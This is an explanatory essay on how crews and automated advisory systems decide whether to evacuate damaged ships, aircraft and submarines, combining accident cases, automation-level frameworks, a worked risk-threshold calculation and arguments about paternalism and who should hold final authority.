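# Stay or Leave: Evacuation Decisions When an Autonomous System and Its Crew Disagree

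## The decision to stay or leave, and the roles a machine can play in it

People aboard a damaged ship, aircraft, spacecraft or submarine sometimes have to decide whether to stay or leave. This decision falls mainly to the crew, who operate the craft from on board, rather than to passengers or operators ashore. Automatic equipment, from smoke detectors to programs that advise survivors in a sunken submarine, also plays a part, and its output can conflict with what the crew believe.

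On 16 April 2012 a Virgin Atlantic Airbus A330 left London Gatwick for Orlando with 317 people aboard. Fifteen minutes into the flight a warning of smoke in the rear cargo hold came on in the cockpit, went off and came back. A member of the flight crew walked through the cabin and found no smoke. The commander turned back and the crew discharged the hold's fire extinguishers, but the warnings continued. After the aircraft landed, a tower controller thought there might be a little smoke under the left engine. A firefighter at the rear of the aircraft saw nothing wrong, but said the draught from the engines could be dispersing any smoke. The warning sounded again and the commander ordered everyone out. There was no fire, but two passengers suffered serious injuries in the evacuation, according to the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Report on the accident to Airbus A330-343, G-VSXY*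 (2014).

All fifteen warnings were false alarms. (The opposite error, a missed alarm, is a failure to warn of a real danger.) Twelve came from one detector with a damaged temperature sensor. The other three came from detectors disturbed by the extinguishing agent, which the crew had released in response to the first warnings. The commander could not have known this, and a real fire in the hold might have looked much the same from the cockpit.

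### Why the choice is hard

An evacuation can injure people even when nothing is wrong with the craft. Passengers evacuated a Ryanair Boeing 737 at Palma de Mallorca in July 2025 after a false fire warning. AVweb's *Ryanair Passengers Hurt In Evacuation* reports that eighteen were injured, some after opening the overwing exits and dropping about 12 feet to the pavement. In a statement published in Arab News' *Several hurt in Ryanair false fire alarm* (2025), the airline mentioned only "very minor injuries", but AVweb reported that some passengers spent the night in hospital.

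The danger is greater at sea. In August 1949 the American submarine USS Cochino had an electrical fire and a battery explosion in a severe storm. The crew tried to save the submarine until a second explosion forced them to cross to another, USS Tusk. Seven people drowned during the transfer. The Naval Undersea Museum's *Saving Submariners* records that six of them were from Tusk.

Escape from a submarine on the seabed adds the effects of pressure. *Feasibility of Using Commercial-Off-the-Shelf Ruggedized Laptop Computers and Independent Power Sources* (Kargher, Ryder and colleagues, 2001) lists four hazards: decompression sickness (gas bubbles forming in the body as pressure falls), lung injury from expanding air, hypothermia and drowning. Submariners who escape also lose the shelter of the hull and have only an insulated suit and a one-person raft at the surface. Partly for these reasons,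 the US Navy prefers that survivors wait for rescue. The Naval Undersea Museum adds that rescue vehicles can reach 2,000 feet, while escape gear works only to about 600 feet, and that rescuers bring a decompression chamber. Shelter matters even more in space, where the crew of the International Space Station moved into its Russian segment in January 2015 after a false alarm for an ammonia leak.

Crews have also died waiting. In 1925 a steamer struck the submarine S-51, which sank in 132 feet of water, and 33 men suffocated inside because the Navy could not reach them. Two years later divers found six men alive in the sunken S-4 by tapping on the hull, but bad weather stopped the salvage and all 40 of the crew died. Rescue is much better now, but it may still take up to a week to arrive, according to Kargher and colleagues, and fire, toxic gas, radiation or flooding may force the survivors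 out sooner.

Flooding can make escape far more dangerous while the crew wait to see whether it stops. Water entering the hull compresses the air the survivors breathe, and the higher the pressure rises, the greater their risk of decompression sickness on the way up. The decision depends on how the available time (how long the place stays survivable) compares with the required time (how long everyone needs to get out), and nobody aboard knows either figure exactly.

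Leaving is usually final, and it can lead to the loss of the craft. The Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad collided with a tanker in November 2018. The collision flooded several compartments, and the frigate ran aground about ten minutes later. All 137 crew survived, seven with minor injuries. They left doors and hatches open when they evacuated, and the frigate sank. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Part two report on the collision between the frigate HNoMS ‘Helge Ingstad’* (2021) concludes that closing them could have kept her afloat.

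### Four roles for a machine

A machine can inform, recommend, act unless a human stops it, or act alone. On a flooding ship, a machine that informs shows the water level in each compartment and leaves the crew to interpret it. A machine that recommends adds a judgement, such as "abandon ship within twenty minutes". A machine that acts unless stopped might start a one-minute countdown and then sound the signal to abandon ship if no one cancels it. A machine that acts alone would sound the signal, or launch the boats, with no human able to intervene.

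An advisory system makes recommendations about an evacuation but can neither carry it out nor block it. The US Navy designed one for sunken submarines, the Submarine Escape and Rescue Expert (SEAREX), a program that gives the senior survivor instructions, reminders and estimates of risk. Kargher and colleagues wrote that no such aid would or should relieve the senior survivor of responsibility for the crew.

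These roles simplify an older scheme from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which dealt with remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The original table ran to three pages, and most later writers use a condensed list of ten levels, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues reproduce and criticise in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011). At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a set of options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 just one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 to level 10 it acts by itself, and the human learns less and less about what it does.

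Recommending corresponds to level 4, acting unless stopped to level 6, and acting alone to levels 7 to 10. Level 5 sits slightly above an advisory system, because the machine can carry out the action itself once it has consent. Informing has no obvious place on the list. When the only options are to stay or to leave, a computer that offers both gives the crew no new information, and one that narrows them down is already recommending.

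Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Designers can automate each to a different degree. A ship's computer could therefore measure the flooding and calculate the time to capsize without human help but have no connection to the lifeboats.

Johnson and colleagues doubt that the levels form an ordered scale. They point out that a computer which merely supplies options may largely determine the decision if it filters them and the human cannot learn of them any other way. In an evacuation, a crew who cannot enter a smoke-filled compartment depend on the sensors inside it, so a display that only informs them may in practice determine what they decide. Johnson and colleagues also note that Sheridan and Verplank wrote their table for "a single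 elemental decisive step". An evacuation has many steps, and one machine could sound the muster signal automatically while only advising on the order to abandon ship.

Designers of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, have adopted similar scales. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these levels to classify risk and places them in the tradition that began with Sheridan and Verplank. At the approver level, the agent involves the user only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs consent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* leaves open how to keep that consent meaningful. The same problem would arise for a captain who had one minute to veto an evacuation during a fire.

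The usual argument for letting a machine act alone is that a person may not have time to respond. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002), in *Principles and Practice of Aviation Psychology*, describe an analysis by the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki, who compared human and automatic control when there is little time for corrective action, as after an engine failure late in the take-off run. In his model, the automation takes the task when the human cannot respond effectively in the time available. Some evacuations are that urgent. At Gatwick, though, 28 minutes passed between the first warning and the order to leave, so the commander had ample time to decide but too little reliable information.

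### Override, final authority and preparatory action

To override another agent is to take control from it or cancel its decision. Either the crew or the machine can do this. For example, a captain might cancel an automatic signal to abandon ship, or a machine might lock the lifeboats against the captain's order. A crew that declines a machine's recommendation has not overridden it, because the decision was the crew's to make.

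Final authority is the recognised power to settle the stay-or-leave decision when people or systems disagree. On a merchant ship it belongs to the master, the person in legal command. The person who holds it may be unreachable when the decision has to be made. In June 2016, smoke filled the cabin of an Airbus A330 parked at London Heathrow, and the cabin crew tried but failed to contact the commander. The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that a flight attendant then began the evacuation.

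Preparatory actions, such as mustering the crew or readying a lifeboat, make leaving quicker but can be undone. They let people respond to a doubtful warning without yet accepting the dangers of leaving, but they work only if everyone understands them. The Gatwick commander had planned to tell the cabin crew to stand by once the aircraft stopped, but he told them to remain seated instead. They took this to mean that there would be no evacuation, so his later order to evacuate surprised them.

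### Three causes of disagreement

Sometimes the machine and the crew have different information. A sensor may register heat behind a panel, where nobody can see it, or a sailor may smell smoke where there is no detector. People aboard the same craft can also have different information, as the cabin crew and the commander did at Heathrow. The remedy is to share it. The machine displays its readings, the crew enter their observations, and someone goes to look if that is safe. The evidence may still conflict, as it did at Gatwick after the commander consulted his crew, the tower and the fire service.

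Two parties can also reach different estimates from the same information. Aboard Helge Ingstad, only two people knew the ship's stability thoroughly, and the crew felt the lack of a working stability calculator throughout. They judged the frigate lost, but later calculations showed that she could have survived, even after the grounding, with her doors and hatches shut. More reports of flooding would not have corrected their estimate, because the crew already knew about the water but had no sound way to work out its consequences. In such cases it helps to examine the reasoning: which assumptions went into the estimate, how well the method has performed before, and whether a specialist ashore reaches the same result. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority recommended a decision support tool aboard and earlier expert help from land.

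The third cause of disagreement is that the two sides weigh the outcomes differently. A machine and a master might agree that a ship has a one in twenty chance of sinking overnight but disagree about whether to leave, because the master also counts the cargo, the risk of an oil spill or the danger to a helicopter crew. Six of the seven people who drowned in the USS Cochino accident were not aboard her, so a program that counted only the people aboard would have left them out. Better sensors and models cannot settle such a dispute, because it is about what matters and how much. Someone has to choose the weights, preferably before the voyage, and someone needs the authority to decide if the parties still disagree in the emergency.

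In practice the three causes overlap, and a crew under pressure may be unable to tell them apart, especially if the machine displays only the word "leave". If it also displays its readings, its estimate and the losses it has counted, the crew have some chance of finding where they disagree with it.

### Two directions of disagreement

Most discussion concerns a machine that recommends leaving when the crew would stay. If the machine is wrong and the crew comply, people get hurt in an unnecessary evacuation, as at Palma. If it is right and they refuse, they may lose their chance to escape.

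Conversely, the crew may want to leave when the machine's estimate favours staying. Obeying a mistaken machine can then be fatal, while rejecting a correct one exposes everyone to the water or the fall and may lose the ship. Helge Ingstad comes close to this pattern, although no machine aboard advised staying, and the crew had more options than staying or simply leaving, since they might have shut the doors and hatches first.

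A crew may treat a silent alarm panel as advice to stay. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) describe two errors that people make when they rely too heavily on automation. In an error of omission, they fail to act because the system gave no alert. In an error of commission, they follow its wrong instructions. Both are forms of overtrust, which means relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants. A crew can therefore overtrust an alarm panel as easily when it is silent as when it sounds. Kahn and colleagues also discuss harm from the opposite bias, against automation, and conclude that keeping a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident.

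Few studies have observed a crew and an advisory system disagreeing about whether to evacuate. At Gatwick the machine gave a warning but no recommendation. Kargher and colleagues kept two laptops for seven days in a cold, humid, pressurised chamber to see whether either could run SEAREX in a sunken submarine, and one met the requirements after modification. They did not test whether frightened survivors would take the program's advice, or whether they should. Evidence on that has to come from related settings, such as accidents in which crews had no adviser, false alarms, and experiments in which volunteers follow or reject a machine's advice with no real risk to their lives.

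## Calculating the risks of staying and of leaving

An advisory system must estimate the danger of staying before it can recommend anything. It bases this estimate on sensor readings, a model of how the fire, water or gas will spread, and a calculation of how long everyone needs to get out. It must then weigh the danger of staying against the danger of leaving, and take account of what the crew have found out.

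### Available time and required time

A sensor measures current conditions in one place, but the people aboard need to know what a corridor will be like when they reach it. For buildings, Fang trained a neural network to predict from a series of temperature readings which parts of a floor will become unsafe, so that electronic exit signs can change before the danger arrives. A case study suggested that the method is feasible. Flooding needs a different model, which tracks the water from one compartment to the next and calculates how the ship will lean as it fills.

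The forecast gives the available time, which fire engineers call the available safe egress time. Kuligowski, Gwynne and colleagues explain in *Guidance for the Model User on Representing Human Behavior in Egress Models* that anyone who justifies a building's design by its expected performance has to quantify this time. Fire engineers call the time needed to evacuate the required safe egress time, and they usually estimate it with computationally demanding simulations. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) propose a faster deep-learning method in *AI-powered safe egress time assessment for complex building fire evacuation*. That speed would be valuable aboard a damaged ship, because a blocked stairway can make an estimate obsolete within minutes.

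Walking is only part of the required time. For passenger ships, *Evacuation Dynamics* (2008) gives the calculation in use when it appeared:

safety factor × (reaction time + walking time) + ⅔ × (embarkation time + launching time) ≤ 60 minutes

Embarkation and launching may take at most 30 minutes. Early in a design, engineers assume the full 30, but count it as only 20 minutes of the hour because some people board the lifeboats while others are still on their way. That leaves 40 minutes for reacting and walking. They calculate a day case and a night case. People react more slowly at night, but this also spreads them out, so there is less crowding. In two further cases, the engineers take the part of the ship that is slowest to assemble and either remove half its stairway capacity or send half its people through a neighbouring zone.

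*Impact of Network Delay and Decision Imperfections in IoT Assisted Cruise Ship* (2023) simulates three decks of a cruise ship, the Yangtze Gold 7, with a single exit. It calculates how long people have to reach the boats by taking the time until the ship capsizes and subtracting the time they need to accept that there is an emergency and start moving, and the time needed to board and launch the boats. If a ship will capsize in 60 minutes, people take 10 minutes to start moving and the boats take 30, then 20 minutes remain for walking. The simulation uses an average speed of 0.67 metres per second on a level deck and a worst case of 0.067. A 100-metre route takes two and a half minutes at the average speed, but 25 minutes in the worst case, which is too long to reach the boats in time.

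Both times are uncertain, so comparing only their averages can mislead. Suppose the available time averages 40 minutes and the required time averages 30, each with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, there is about a 24% chance that time runs out before everyone is off. A display that showed only the averages would make the ten-minute margin look comfortable.

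### A model of a flooding ship

*Process, methods and tools for ship damage stability and flooding risk assessment* (Vassalos, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to calculate both times for a damaged passenger ship. The method combines two programs, PROTEUS, which simulates the flooding and the ship's movement in waves, and EVI, which simulates each person aboard individually.

The analysis begins with a large number of hypothetical accidents. For each one, a computer randomly draws the ship's loading, the sea state and the position and size of the hole, using accident statistics for the damage, and PROTEUS simulates what follows. The ship survives some runs and capsizes in others, and the capsize times form a curve of the probability of loss against time. If the curve climbs steeply at the start, the ship tends to capsize soon after the damage, before an evacuation can get far.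 If it climbs later, the usual cause of loss is gradual flooding, which gives people more time.

A ship with the same damage in the same sea state can either survive or capsize, because no two series of waves are alike. Vassalos and colleagues therefore repeat each case many times. They call the range of sea states in which capsize is possible but not certain the "capsize band". Within that band, even an adviser who knew everything about the hole could give the master only a probability.

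EVI then simulates an evacuation for each accident that ends in the loss of the ship, using the flooding data from PROTEUS. People walk more slowly as the deck tilts and as the water around them gets deeper. The ship's motion makes them fall or take wrong turns, and flooding closes some routes. Over many runs, the two programs give the probability that the evacuation finishes before the capsize.

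The standard analysis is much cruder. The current guidelines of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, use simplified day and night scenarios and do not explicitly include floodwater or the movement of a damaged ship. An empirical safety factor represents everything the crew do to manage the emergency. Vassalos and colleagues believe these scenarios do not reflect any real emergency.

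Their own paper describes a method and reports no new test data. They write that the method has been applied to sample ships, with all the major European builders of passenger ships involved, and that the results met expectations. That is weaker evidence than agreement with a measured evacuation. Kim, Roh and Han (2019), in *Passenger Evacuation Simulation of MV SEWOL Considering the Heeling Angle Change*, came closer to such a test by checking their model against the IMO's test items and data from a full-scale evacuation trial on a large ferry. They then used it to predict what would have happened on the Sewol, a South Korean ferry that capsized in 2014, if the passengers had received a timely order to leave. A trial can check how people walk and queue, but the part of the model that matters most for the Sewol is the hardest to test because a trial cannot include a real capsize.

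The flooding method has another gap when used to advise a crew. Its final measure, the potential loss of life, is the frequency of accidents and breaches multiplied by the probabilities of the sea state and of capsize, the fatality rate and the number of people aboard. It therefore leaves out deaths in the evacuation of a ship that would not have capsized. This omission hardly matters to a designer comparing two hulls, but a master deciding whether to leave needs to weigh the risk of evacuating against the risk of staying.

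### An AI model for burning buildings

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced Safe Step, an AI model that picks evacuation routes during a fire. NIST's *New AI Model Shows How to Evacuate for Fires One Safe Step* explains that researchers trained the model on building layouts and simulated fires using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a score. The score depended on the fractional effective dose, a measure of how much toxic gas a person has taken in along the route. In use, the model would rely on live sensor readings without having to simulate the fire.

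A conventional program looks for the shortest route under present conditions. If a hallway has only a little smoke, the program sends people across it to the nearest exit, which may be deadly by the time they arrive. Safe Step can predict the change and send them to a more distant exit.

Fang, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a Tenability-based Path Planning Model for Building Fire Evacuations*, compared Safe Step with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. In one test case, people on Safe Step's route would have been exposed to about 62% less toxic gas. In another, Safe Step found a usable route where Dijkstra's algorithm failed. In a more complex building, Safe Step consistently found routes with lower exposure from arbitrary starting points. The study compared only calculated routes, so it does not show whether people would follow the signs.

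The current version of Safe Step handles a single storey and leaves out the crowding that occurs when many people head for the same door. NIST plans to add crowding by modelling each occupant separately, and its researchers expect such technology to start appearing in five to ten years. A ship would be harder to handle than an office because it has several decks and its stairs tilt. More importantly, Safe Step finds a route for someone who is already leaving and does not compare leaving with staying. That comparison is seldom needed in most buildings, where the street outside is safe, but it matters on a ship, where the exit leads to the sea.

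Any estimate of the time required also depends on how people behave. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* that in one earlier model, everyone followed the plan at a constant speed through exits of unlimited capacity. They built their own model from an experiment in which 14 people heard a smoke alarm and a remotely controlled robot tried to lead them out. Two people did not follow the robot, and the researchers left them out of the data. The model can therefore predict how followers move, but not how people behave when they go their own way or stay put. Such people matter a great deal because the evacuation isn't over until the last person is off. The same paper cites a psychological model in which about 75% of people respond to the start of a disaster by doing nothing.

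### The leaving threshold

Suppose that the danger is real with probability *p*. If it is real, a person who stays dies with probability *s*; if it is not, staying is harmless. Leaving kills with probability *l* in either case. The risk of death is then *p* × *s* for staying and *l* for leaving, so a person should leave when *p* × *s* is greater than *l*. Dividing both sides by *s* gives the leaving threshold:

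leave when *p* > *l* / *s*

In an invented example, six people are aboard a workboat in a rough sea when a gas alarm sounds. If there is a dangerous leak, each person who stays has a 50% chance of dying, so *s* is 0.5. Getting into the life raft in these waves carries a 5% chance of death, so *l* is 0.05. The threshold is 0.05 / 0.5, or 10%. The crew should leave if the probability of a dangerous leak is above 10%, even though most evacuations at probabilities just above 10% would turn out to be unnecessary.

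The threshold depends heavily on the weather. In a calm sea *l* might be 0.005, and then a 1% chance of a leak would be enough to justify leaving. In a storm with *l* at 0.2, the crew should stay unless the probability exceeds 40%. A machine that measured gas perfectly but had no information about the sea could not tell which of these thresholds applied. (SEAREX, the program for sunken submarines, has to deal with the same problem when it compares escape with waiting for rescue.)

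If leaving is deadlier than staying, the threshold rises above 100%, and people should stay even when they are certain of the danger. This can happen when they have waited too long to leave. Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *NIST releases new wildfire evacuation guidance for high-risk communities* describes "decision zones" that help responders decide when to switch from evacuating people to sheltering them, based on how close the fire is.

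The formula assumes that a leak makes leaving no more dangerous, which may be wrong if people have to pass through the gas to reach the raft. Suppose the risk of dying while leaving is 0.1 if the leak is real and 0.05 if it is not. The overall risk of death is then 0.5*p* for staying and 0.1*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) for leaving. These are equal when *p* is about 11%, so the change hardly affects this example. The assumption would matter much more if the only way to the raft led past the leak.

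The rule also minimises expected deaths, which is a choice about values. An explosion would probably kill all six people or none, and under the formula, an even chance of losing everyone is as bad as the certain loss of three. A master who especially wanted to avoid losing the whole crew would leave at a lower probability of explosion.

### Combining the alarm with the crew's own check

The alarm on the workboat detects 95% of dangerous leaks, but it also sounds on 5% of the occasions when there is no leak. Before it sounds, the probability of a leak is 1%. In 10,000 such occasions, there would be a leak on 100, and the alarm would sound on 95 of those. It would also sound on 495 of the other 9,900. Of the 590 alarms, 95 would be real, so *p* is about 16%. This is above the threshold, so the crew should leave.

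If the alarm sounds on 10% of the occasions without a leak, there are 990 false alarms instead of 495. The probability that an alarm is real falls to 8.8%, and now the crew should stay. The leak, the boat and the sea are the same in both cases, and so is the noise the crew hear. The advice depends on the alarm's false-alarm rate, which someone must have measured beforehand. (A high rate does further harm if people respond more slowly after many false alarms.)

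The same calculation is easier to extend using odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The better alarm is 19 times as likely to sound when there is a leak as when there is not, since 95% is 19 times 5%. Multiplying the odds by 19 gives 19 to 99, which is a probability of about 16%, as before. Each new piece of independent evidence multiplies the odds in the same way, whether it comes from a machine or a person.

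Now suppose a member of the crew goes to look and finds no sign of gas. If this result is one fifth as likely when there is a leak as when there is not, it divides the odds of a leak by five. The probability of a leak drops from 16% to 3.7%, well below the threshold, and the crew should stay.

How much the check should change the decision depends on how well it can detect the danger. If the gas has no smell and the sailor has no meter, a clear result may be almost as likely with a leak as without one. If it is 0.8 times as likely, for example, the probability of a leak falls only to 13%, and the advice is still to leave. A clear result changes the decision here only if that ratio is below about 0.58. The Gatwick crew faced a similar difficulty because finding no smoke in the passenger cabin was limited evidence about the cargo hold underneath.

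This gives the machine and the crew a way to settle disagreements that arise from different information. The crew enter what they found, and the machine applies a ratio that reflects how reliable such checks have been. If a sailor reports no gas, the machine treats the report as evidence and can change its recommendation, and nobody has to decide whether to trust the human or the machine in general.

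### Checking before leaving

So far we have assumed that checking adds no risk, but a check takes time, and escaping late may be more dangerous than escaping at once. Suppose a check always gives the right answer, and that if there is a leak, the delay raises each person's risk of dying in the escape to 0.15. If there is no leak, everyone stays aboard safely. Each person's risk of dying if the crew checks first is then *p* × 0.15.

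| Risk of death for each person | Alarm with 5% false alarms (*p* = 16%) | Alarm with 10% false alarms (*p* = 8.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay without checking | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| Leave at once | 5% | 5% |
| Check, then leave if there is a leak | 2.4% | 1.3% |

Checking is the best option with either alarm. Being able to check also raises the probability at which the crew should leave immediately from 10% to 33%, because leaving is now compared with checking rather than with staying. A machine that offered only "stay" or "leave" would recommend evacuating at 16%, even though checking is better.

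The benefit of checking first disappears if the delay is too dangerous. At a probability of 16%, leaving at once is the better choice when the risk of a late escape is above about 0.31. If that risk would be 0.35, the crew should leave immediately, unless they can lower it to 0.15 by putting on their lifejackets and readying the raft while one of them checks. In that case, they should check first.

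A real check will sometimes be wrong. Suppose it gives a clear result in 18% of cases with a leak and 90% of cases without one, which keeps the ratio of one fifth. The crew stay if the result is clear and leave otherwise. Some crews will then stay with an undetected leak, and others will get into the raft when there is no leak. At *p* = 16%, the total risk is about 3.8% for each person, still lower than the 5% for leaving at once. Leaving at once becomes better when the late-escape risk exceeds about 0.24, down from 0.31.

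These figures leave out the danger to the person who checks. With the perfect check, the six people together face about 0.155 fewer expected deaths than if they all left immediately. Sending one of them to look therefore reduces expected deaths as long as it adds less than about 15 percentage points to that person's risk of dying. This calculation doesn't settle whether it is fair to ask someone to take such a risk for the others, but a remote camera or a second gas detector would avoid the question.

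### Where the calculation fails

Multiplying the odds works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose the alarm with a 10% false-alarm rate sounds, and a second display on the bridge also shows gas. If the display has its own sensor with the same error rates, and the two sensors' errors are unrelated, the probability of gas rises from 8.8% to 48%. If the alarm and the display use the same sensor, the probability stays at 8.8%. A program that counted the reading twice would rank the crew's options wrongly and advise them to leave at once. This could easily have happened at Gatwick, where one faulty detector produced most of the warnings. People can make the same mistake if an officer reads the panel and reports "gas in the engine room", and someone enters this as a separate observation.

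Risk estimates are less reliable for unfamiliar hazards. An alarm's hit rate and false-alarm rate depend on the conditions in which they were measured, and may be badly wrong for another gas or for a detector that has been soaked in seawater. Models of spread and escape can also fail in new conditions. Nayyar and Wagner (2023), in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, point out that people's behaviour in a small, unthreatening fire is unlikely to predict what they do after an explosion, and that an earthquake can make a building's map unusable. A collision can likewise make a ship's plans unusable. The program may still produce a precise figure, because the calculation does not detect that the situation differs from those its data came from.

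The probabilities also have to be well calibrated, meaning that when a system reports a 16% chance of danger, the danger is real about 16% of the time. If it is real only 5% of the time, the crew of the workboat would leave at a risk of 5% each when the risk of staying was 2.5%. If a system reports 8% when the true figure is 25%, they would stay at a risk of 12.5%. The starting probability, which is the chance of a leak before taking the alarm into account, is especially hard to get right. With the better alarm, the advice changes from leaving to staying if this probability is below about 0.6% rather than 1%. Serious leaks are too rare for any single boat's records to distinguish between those figures, so the estimate has to come from the records of many vessels, which may differ from this one.

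The crew can sometimes make a decision without knowing the probability precisely. If they know only that it is between 4% and 20%, they cannot tell whether staying is better than leaving immediately, because the range includes the 10% threshold. But the imperfect check is better than both throughout that range. In the workboat example, it is the best option from about 2% to 22%, provided that the estimates of its accuracy and of the danger of a late escape are roughly right.

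## Should the crew have the last word? The arguments

On the morning of 2 November 1997 the trawler Northern Voyager began taking on water, and her master called the US Coast Guard for pumps. Professional Mariner reports that in less than an hour the Coast Guard decided the pumps were not keeping up. The Coast Guard ordered everyone off because it feared she would capsize at any second. The master objected, and according to MarineLink's *USCG May Forcibly Evacuate Vessel in Distress* (2003) an officer warned him that the Coast Guard would use force if necessary. He left, and the trawler sank 55 minutes later by MarineLink's account and nearly two hours later by Professional Mariner's.

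The vessel's owner sued, and a federal appeals court held that the Coast Guard may order a forcible evacuation when lives are in danger. Humans overrode the master in this case, but a machine with the same power would raise the same problem of whether to advise or compel a master who estimates the risk differently.

### What the crew know

One judge, Torruella, dissented in *Thames Shipyard and Repair Company v. United States* (2003), writing that the ruling takes the decision away from "the person best qualified and most knowledgeable regarding his vessel". A master knows things that few sensors record, such as how his ship usually rolls, which pump tends to fail and which of his crew he can rely on to launch a boat in the dark.

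The master's knowledge is a good reason to listen to him, but it doesn't show that he should have the last word, because he can enter much of it into the program, as the workboat's crew could with their gas check. The argument is stronger for knowledge that nobody can enter, because there is no time or the designers never provided for it. A program with no field for the master's sense that the vessel "feels wrong" cannot use that observation, however reliable it is.

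The machine also has information that the crew lack, such as the temperature behind a bulkhead. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that people should weigh an AI system's output alongside other reasons rather than let it replace their own judgement. It also warns that irrational scepticism can lead people to reject better judgements in favour of worse ones. If a machine that took in the crew's reports were consistently more accurate than the crew, the argument from knowledge would favour the machine.

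The Northern Voyager case does not settle whether the crew should have the last word. The ship stayed afloat longer than the Coast Guard feared, but it did sink, and nobody knows whether more pumping would have saved the ship or killed the people doing it.

### Whose lives are at risk

A second argument for the crew is that they are the ones who may die. Its classic source is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which describes a person about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if collapse is a risk rather than a certainty, only he can judge whether his reason for crossing justifies it, so others should warn him but not stop him.

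Flooding is usually a danger of this uncertain kind, so Mill's rule favours an adviser over a machine with the power to compel. But Mill makes exceptions for children, for people who are delirious, and for anyone in a "state of excitement or absorption" that prevents full reflection. Most people aboard a sinking ship are excited in that sense. If ordinary fear were enough, the exception would cover nearly every evacuation and the rule would protect nobody. A narrower reading would cover only people who cannot take in the warning, for example because smoke has left them confused. (An incapacity exception, which lets a machine act when no one aboard can decide, follows this reading.)

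Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good. Gerald Dworkin's entry *Paternalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2002) gives three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, lacks that person's consent, and is done only to benefit them. A machine that warns a crew and leaves them free to choose does not meet the first condition, but one that locked the lifeboats to keep them aboard would. A machine that hid a high risk estimate to prevent panic might also meet it, because withholding information that people have a right to is a form of interference.

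Joel Feinberg defended a limited version, soft paternalism. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) summarises it as the view that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially involuntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. On this view, a stranger may hold the man at the bridge until he understands its condition, but must then let him go. A shipboard program could similarly ask the master to confirm that he has seen the flooding report before it accepts his refusal.

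Dworkin's entry also separates mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. Weak paternalism permits interference only when people have chosen a poor means to their own ends. Strong paternalism also permits it when their ends are mistaken. Almost everyone aboard a damaged ship wants to live, so a crew who stay because they misjudge her stability have made a mistake of fact, and weak paternalism could justify forcing them off. This is a serious argument for machine authority, but it assumes that the machine has the facts right. When the machine is wrong, it interferes with people who have made no mistake.

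Better machines would change the answer more for some objections to paternalism than for others. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes one objection that allowing paternalism does more harm than good in the long run, and another that it violates a right of autonomy whatever its results. Strong enough evidence of a machine's accuracy could answer the first but not the second. Dworkin, in his earlier article *Paternalism*, finds both arguments in Mill and holds that the utilitarian one, about harm and good, supports only a presumption against interference, which other considerations can outweigh.

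Consent in advance avoids much of the difficulty. Dworkin suggests that people might agree to a rule forcing them to wear seat belts because they know they will be careless later. A crew might likewise agree before sailing that a machine may sound the evacuation signal under stated conditions. The machine would then be carrying out the crew's earlier decision, provided they understood how often it gave false alarms and could have refused without losing their jobs.

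### Passengers and rescuers

The argument from consent supports a lone sailor who chooses to stay with a sinking yacht much more strongly than it supports a captain who refuses to evacuate 300 passengers. The captain is risking other people's lives, and Mill's defence of voluntary choice makes an explicit exception for interference "for the sake of others". Overriding him would therefore not be paternalism. His claim to the last word has to rest on his competence or on the need for one recognised commander.

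The passengers have not consented to the machine's authority. Most of them cannot inspect the damage or judge the program, so they depend on whoever decides. If they could choose beforehand, they would have good reason to prefer whichever decision-maker was more likely to get them home, and that might be a machine. Junior crew members are in a similar position because they are under the captain's orders and may disagree with them, even though the captain's authority is supposed to protect their freedom.

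Refusing to evacuate can also endanger rescuers. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the theologian James Keenan told Religion News Service that nearly everyone who can leave has a duty to go, because staying may endanger them. He allowed rare exceptions, such as people with autistic children. Ray Nothstine, an editor quoted in the Acton Institute's *Is It Ethical to Defy Evacuation Orders?*, replied that some people stay for good moral reasons, such as looking after elderly neighbours who cannot leave.

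At sea, the duty to rescuers does not always favour leaving. Most of those who drowned after the USS Cochino fire were crew of the submarine that came to help. A crew who climb into a raft in a storm may need a more dangerous rescue than a crew who wait aboard until morning. The risk to rescuers therefore has to be estimated for both staying and leaving, and the argument counts against whichever choice exposes them more.

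The debate on forced evacuation ashore adds a practical condition, that people must be able to leave. Fairchild, Colgrove and colleagues (2013), in *Ethical and Legal Challenges Posed by mandatory Hurricane Evacuation*, note that when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, 70,000 to 100,000 people stayed in New Orleans despite an order to leave, some because they were unable to go. They discuss paternalism and compulsion, and also ask which precautions are justified when the danger is uncertain and what the authorities owe the people they order to leave. Just as an order does not help residents without transport, a machine's order to leave does not help a crew if the fire has reached the boats.

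### The same mistake on every ship

If one program had final authority across a fleet, a single fault could force every crew into the same error. FEE's opinion article *Evacuation and the Danger of Mindless Obedience* (2017) similarly argues that if everyone had obeyed the order to leave before a hurricane, and the storm had then struck a crowded highway, they would all have been in its path.

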